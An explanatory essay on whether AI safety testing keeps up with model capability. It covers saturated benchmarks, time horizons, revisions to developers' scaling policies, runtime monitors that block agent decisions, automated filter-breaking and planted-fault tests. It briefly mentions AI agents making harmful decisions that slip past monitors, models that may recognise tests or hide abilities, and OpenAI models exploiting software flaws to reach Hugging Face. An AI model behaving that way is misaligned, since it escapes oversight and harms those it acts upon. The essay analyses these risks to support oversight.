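A test of a dangerous ability is most useful while models fail it. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a pathogen is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Once a model can answer them, the developer loses that reassurance but still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill, materials and time. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them.

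Anthropic's models pass most of the tests for biological weapons risk that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low (Anthropic, 2026). But these tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026, it decided that its model Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

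A survey that small can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten of the company's researchers thought the model could do the job, there would be about a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that none of the 16 surveyed held that view. A larger survey would solve that problem, but not the risk that colleagues who use the same model for the same work all misjudge it in the same way.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated too. The company still rated the risk as low, though less confidently, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

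Ordinary benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, published three versions of its main index within about a week. In the first, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. The company then dropped a saturated science test and added new ones, and the lead shrank to 57–55. More new tests brought both models to 53. The five-point lead that a buyer or regulator might have relied on depended largely on the choice of tests.

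### Tasks that take a week

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It bases each task's length on how long people take to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year.

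METR has struggled to write test tasks fast enough to keep up with AI models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger collection as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limit of its ability. METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

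Because so few hard tasks are left, the results depend more on the statistical method. When METR corrected one modelling mistake, its time horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

Testing models on longer tasks takes more human labor because people have to do the tasks too. Suppose a test has 30 tasks that each take a working week, and three people attempt each one. That is 90 weeks of skilled work before any model is tested. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, an equally demanding test a year later will need 900 weeks of work, with each attempt lasting ten weeks. METR's newest collection includes tasks whose human completion times are only estimates.

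Running the model is cheap by comparison, at least on short tasks. The average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1. At those prices, the 300 clean runs that the rule of three requires for a 1% limit would cost about $1,000 with Astra and $2,300 with Fable. But if a person needs two hours to check each run, the checking takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

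Models have also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Still, benchmark results can overstate how well a model does real office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart overstates, by a large and growing margin, how long a task AI can handle in real research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from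 the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend METR's curve for years, but it is less reassuring for testers. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in seven months, so its agents are taking on longer work even by the less favorable measure.

### Results that expire

METR reviewed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July 2026 and published the review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. Four days after that, Anthropic issued the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. The laboratory trial on biological weapons had a similar problem, since Anthropic found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

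Suppose a company releases a new model every ten weeks, and a full evaluation of each model starts at release and takes six weeks. The company's newest model then has no result for six of every ten weeks. If longer test tasks stretch the evaluation to ten weeks, each result will arrive just as the company replaces the model.

Testing more often doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic originally planned to repeat its full tests every three months. In 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

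A system can also change while its model stays the same. If the parcel robot gets a new camera, the team needs to repeat its tests with the child in the doorway. If a chatbot gains access to users' email, old tests of its advice are little help in predicting whether it will send a message without permission. A repair also needs new evidence, as Waymo learned from its school-bus update.

### Rare faults at scale

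In August 2026, AI agents doing research and engineering inside Anthropic made more than a billion decisions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in 10 million decisions would occur about 100 times.

An automated monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about 21,000 decisions, or one in 47,000. It is hard to know how many it should have blocked, but if every block was justified and the monitor caught 90% of harmful decisions, about 2,400 got through. A second system reviewed records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. If the agents' work grew tenfold and nothing else changed, those people would receive about 500 cases a week.

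The same arithmetic applies to robots. In a fleet of driverless cars that covers two million miles a week, a fault that appears once in 20 million miles turns up about every ten weeks. In a fleet ten times as large, it turns up about every week, even though no car has become more dangerous.

### Pass marks for models that don't exist yet

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from that December, also ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, so both policies apply test-first development to a whole company.

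Unlike a programmer's speed test, which contains a number, these thresholds describe an ability in words, so the company must decide later what evidence would show that a model has it. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected and has revised the policy eight times. These are some of the main changes, with the company's reasons.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
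|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A general argument that a model is far from a threshold replaced tests specified in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict |
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next level of safeguards before its models reached the current one | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats didn't depend on theft |
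| February 2026 | Anthropic separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry | If one company pauses alone, less careful rivals set the pace |
| July 2026 | Faster research through AI no longer counts if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is for progress that feeds on itself |

The July change concerns AI research, for which Anthropic has a numerical threshold. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing and better methods used to make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective each year.

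*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an investigation in which METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes the threshold of 2, so METR couldn't determine whether Anthropic had reached it, even with careful measurement and unusual access to the company's data.

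Anthropic's own statements show the same uncertainty. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November 2026, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. But judging the threshold by expected models is closer to forecasting than testing.

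Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its current policy, it has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it doesn't match them. It may pause in other cases but hasn't promised to.

OpenAI started rewriting its framework in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each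 step.

In response, OpenAI now requires a monitor that checks internal activity at every token during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitor is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing needed.

### Whether the companies moved the goalposts

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers setting public goals.

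*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, takes a middle position. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in its policy that it won't keep. It welcomes the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

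The record supports some of this criticism. Anthropic relaxed its security standard for insiders in the same month that it first had to apply the standard. The February 2026 rewrite also removed the fixed consequence for a bad result, which is the most useful feature of a test written in advance. But Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold in July and still declared in November that it had met the threshold, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only changing thresholds to avoid meeting them.

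Teams will also sometimes have to revise a test, for example when they discover that a speed test measures the wrong wheel. The danger comes when the people who want the release choose the new pass mark after seeing the result, which is similar to the mistake Beck warns about, copying a program's output into its test. Requiring an outside body to approve each change, and keeping the old threshold in force until it does, could reduce that danger.

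### Using models to test models

The improvements that make models harder to test also give testers better tools. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. It built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those that people submitted between April and September. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

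Anthropic itself judged that comparison, and doing better than people doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of that number. Suppose the automated system finds 60 weaknesses and people find 40, with 30 in common. The people found half of the system's 60, so if their 40 are also half of all weaknesses, there are about 80 in total. Together the searches found 70, so about 10 remain. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy weaknesses, for the reason Littlewood and colleagues gave.

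Safeguards have improved in some cases. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break for certain harmful requests. But the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

Models are less useful for deciding what to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In a separate task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automated testing may therefore produce more of the tests people already know how to write without finding hazards nobody has imagined.

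A model may also share a blind spot with the model it tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of part of the company's risk assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes in the argument, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude has hidden faults. The report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

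### What a proof can and can't cover

For some software, engineers can replace a sample of tests with a mathematical proof. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof can cover every pair. In the past, experts needed years to write such proofs for real programs, so few projects could use them.

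In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to make it crash, and turned them into exact mathematical statements. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof.

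The work also found bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in software that decodes images, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random testing would be very unlikely to find it. When Claude found such a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version correct.

The proof checker solves the oracle problem for this kind of work. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is small and has itself been proved correct, so it would be very hard for a more capable model to get a false proof accepted.

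But the proofs cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions that someone has stated. The proofs in Anthropic's project apply to simple programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Proving that a program won't crash doesn't show that it does what its users want. For the parcel robot, engineers might prove that the controller never orders a speed above 0.8 metres per second, but not that the camera recognises every child, because nobody can define "a child in a doorway" exactly in pixels, and honesty in a language model is just as hard to define.

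Proofs may help most with the barriers around a test. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting unknown software flaws, and proofs could rule out some flaws like these. Proofs couldn't have prevented the failures in tests where someone left the internet connection open.

### Access and time for outsiders

Outside evaluators can notice what a company misses or prefers not to see, but they depend on the company for information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a one-month assessment window. For its later study of Anthropic, METR received internal test scores, computing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It wrote a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

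The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Such disclosure stops a company from presenting a censored report as complete, but other researchers still can't check the reasoning. Anthropic has good reason to protect its research methods, and it shared more with METR than most companies share with anyone. Lawmakers or a regulator could see the full version without making it public.

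Outside reviewers are short of time as well as access. Anthropic's policy asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, and the company's August report ran to 186 pages. Evaluators who work inside a company could start before a model is finished. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of this.

### How to tell whether the gap is closing

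Testing is keeping up with capability best where people can state exactly what counts as a failure, such as a crash or a forbidden answer. In these cases, better models make tests cheaper and find faults that people missed. Testing seems to be falling further behind on broad questions, such as whether a model could speed up dangerous research or would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. These questions matter most for severe harm, and companies increasingly answer them with surveys and judgement.

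Effort on safety is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to results, because a company could double its effort and still fall behind if testing became three times as hard. Anthropic used about 6% of its computing for AI research on safety work during one week in July 2026. At OpenAI, staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

The delay before outside evaluators reach a verdict is more informative. It was 16 weeks for Anthropic's July models. If the delay becomes shorter than the usual time between releases, evaluators will be judging models that are still the newest. Companies could also publish the share of serious incidents they found before outsiders did, and how long each incident had gone unnoticed. These figures need to be reported with the number of decisions or miles they cover.

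The most direct way to measure whether testing keeps pace would be to plant faults. With each new generation of models, an independent group could train several hidden faults into a copy, some common and some rare, and give a company's testers a fixed time to find them. If testers found eight in ten in one generation and five in ten in the next, testing would be falling behind, even if every published safety score had improved. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trend across generations would be more trustworthy than any single result.
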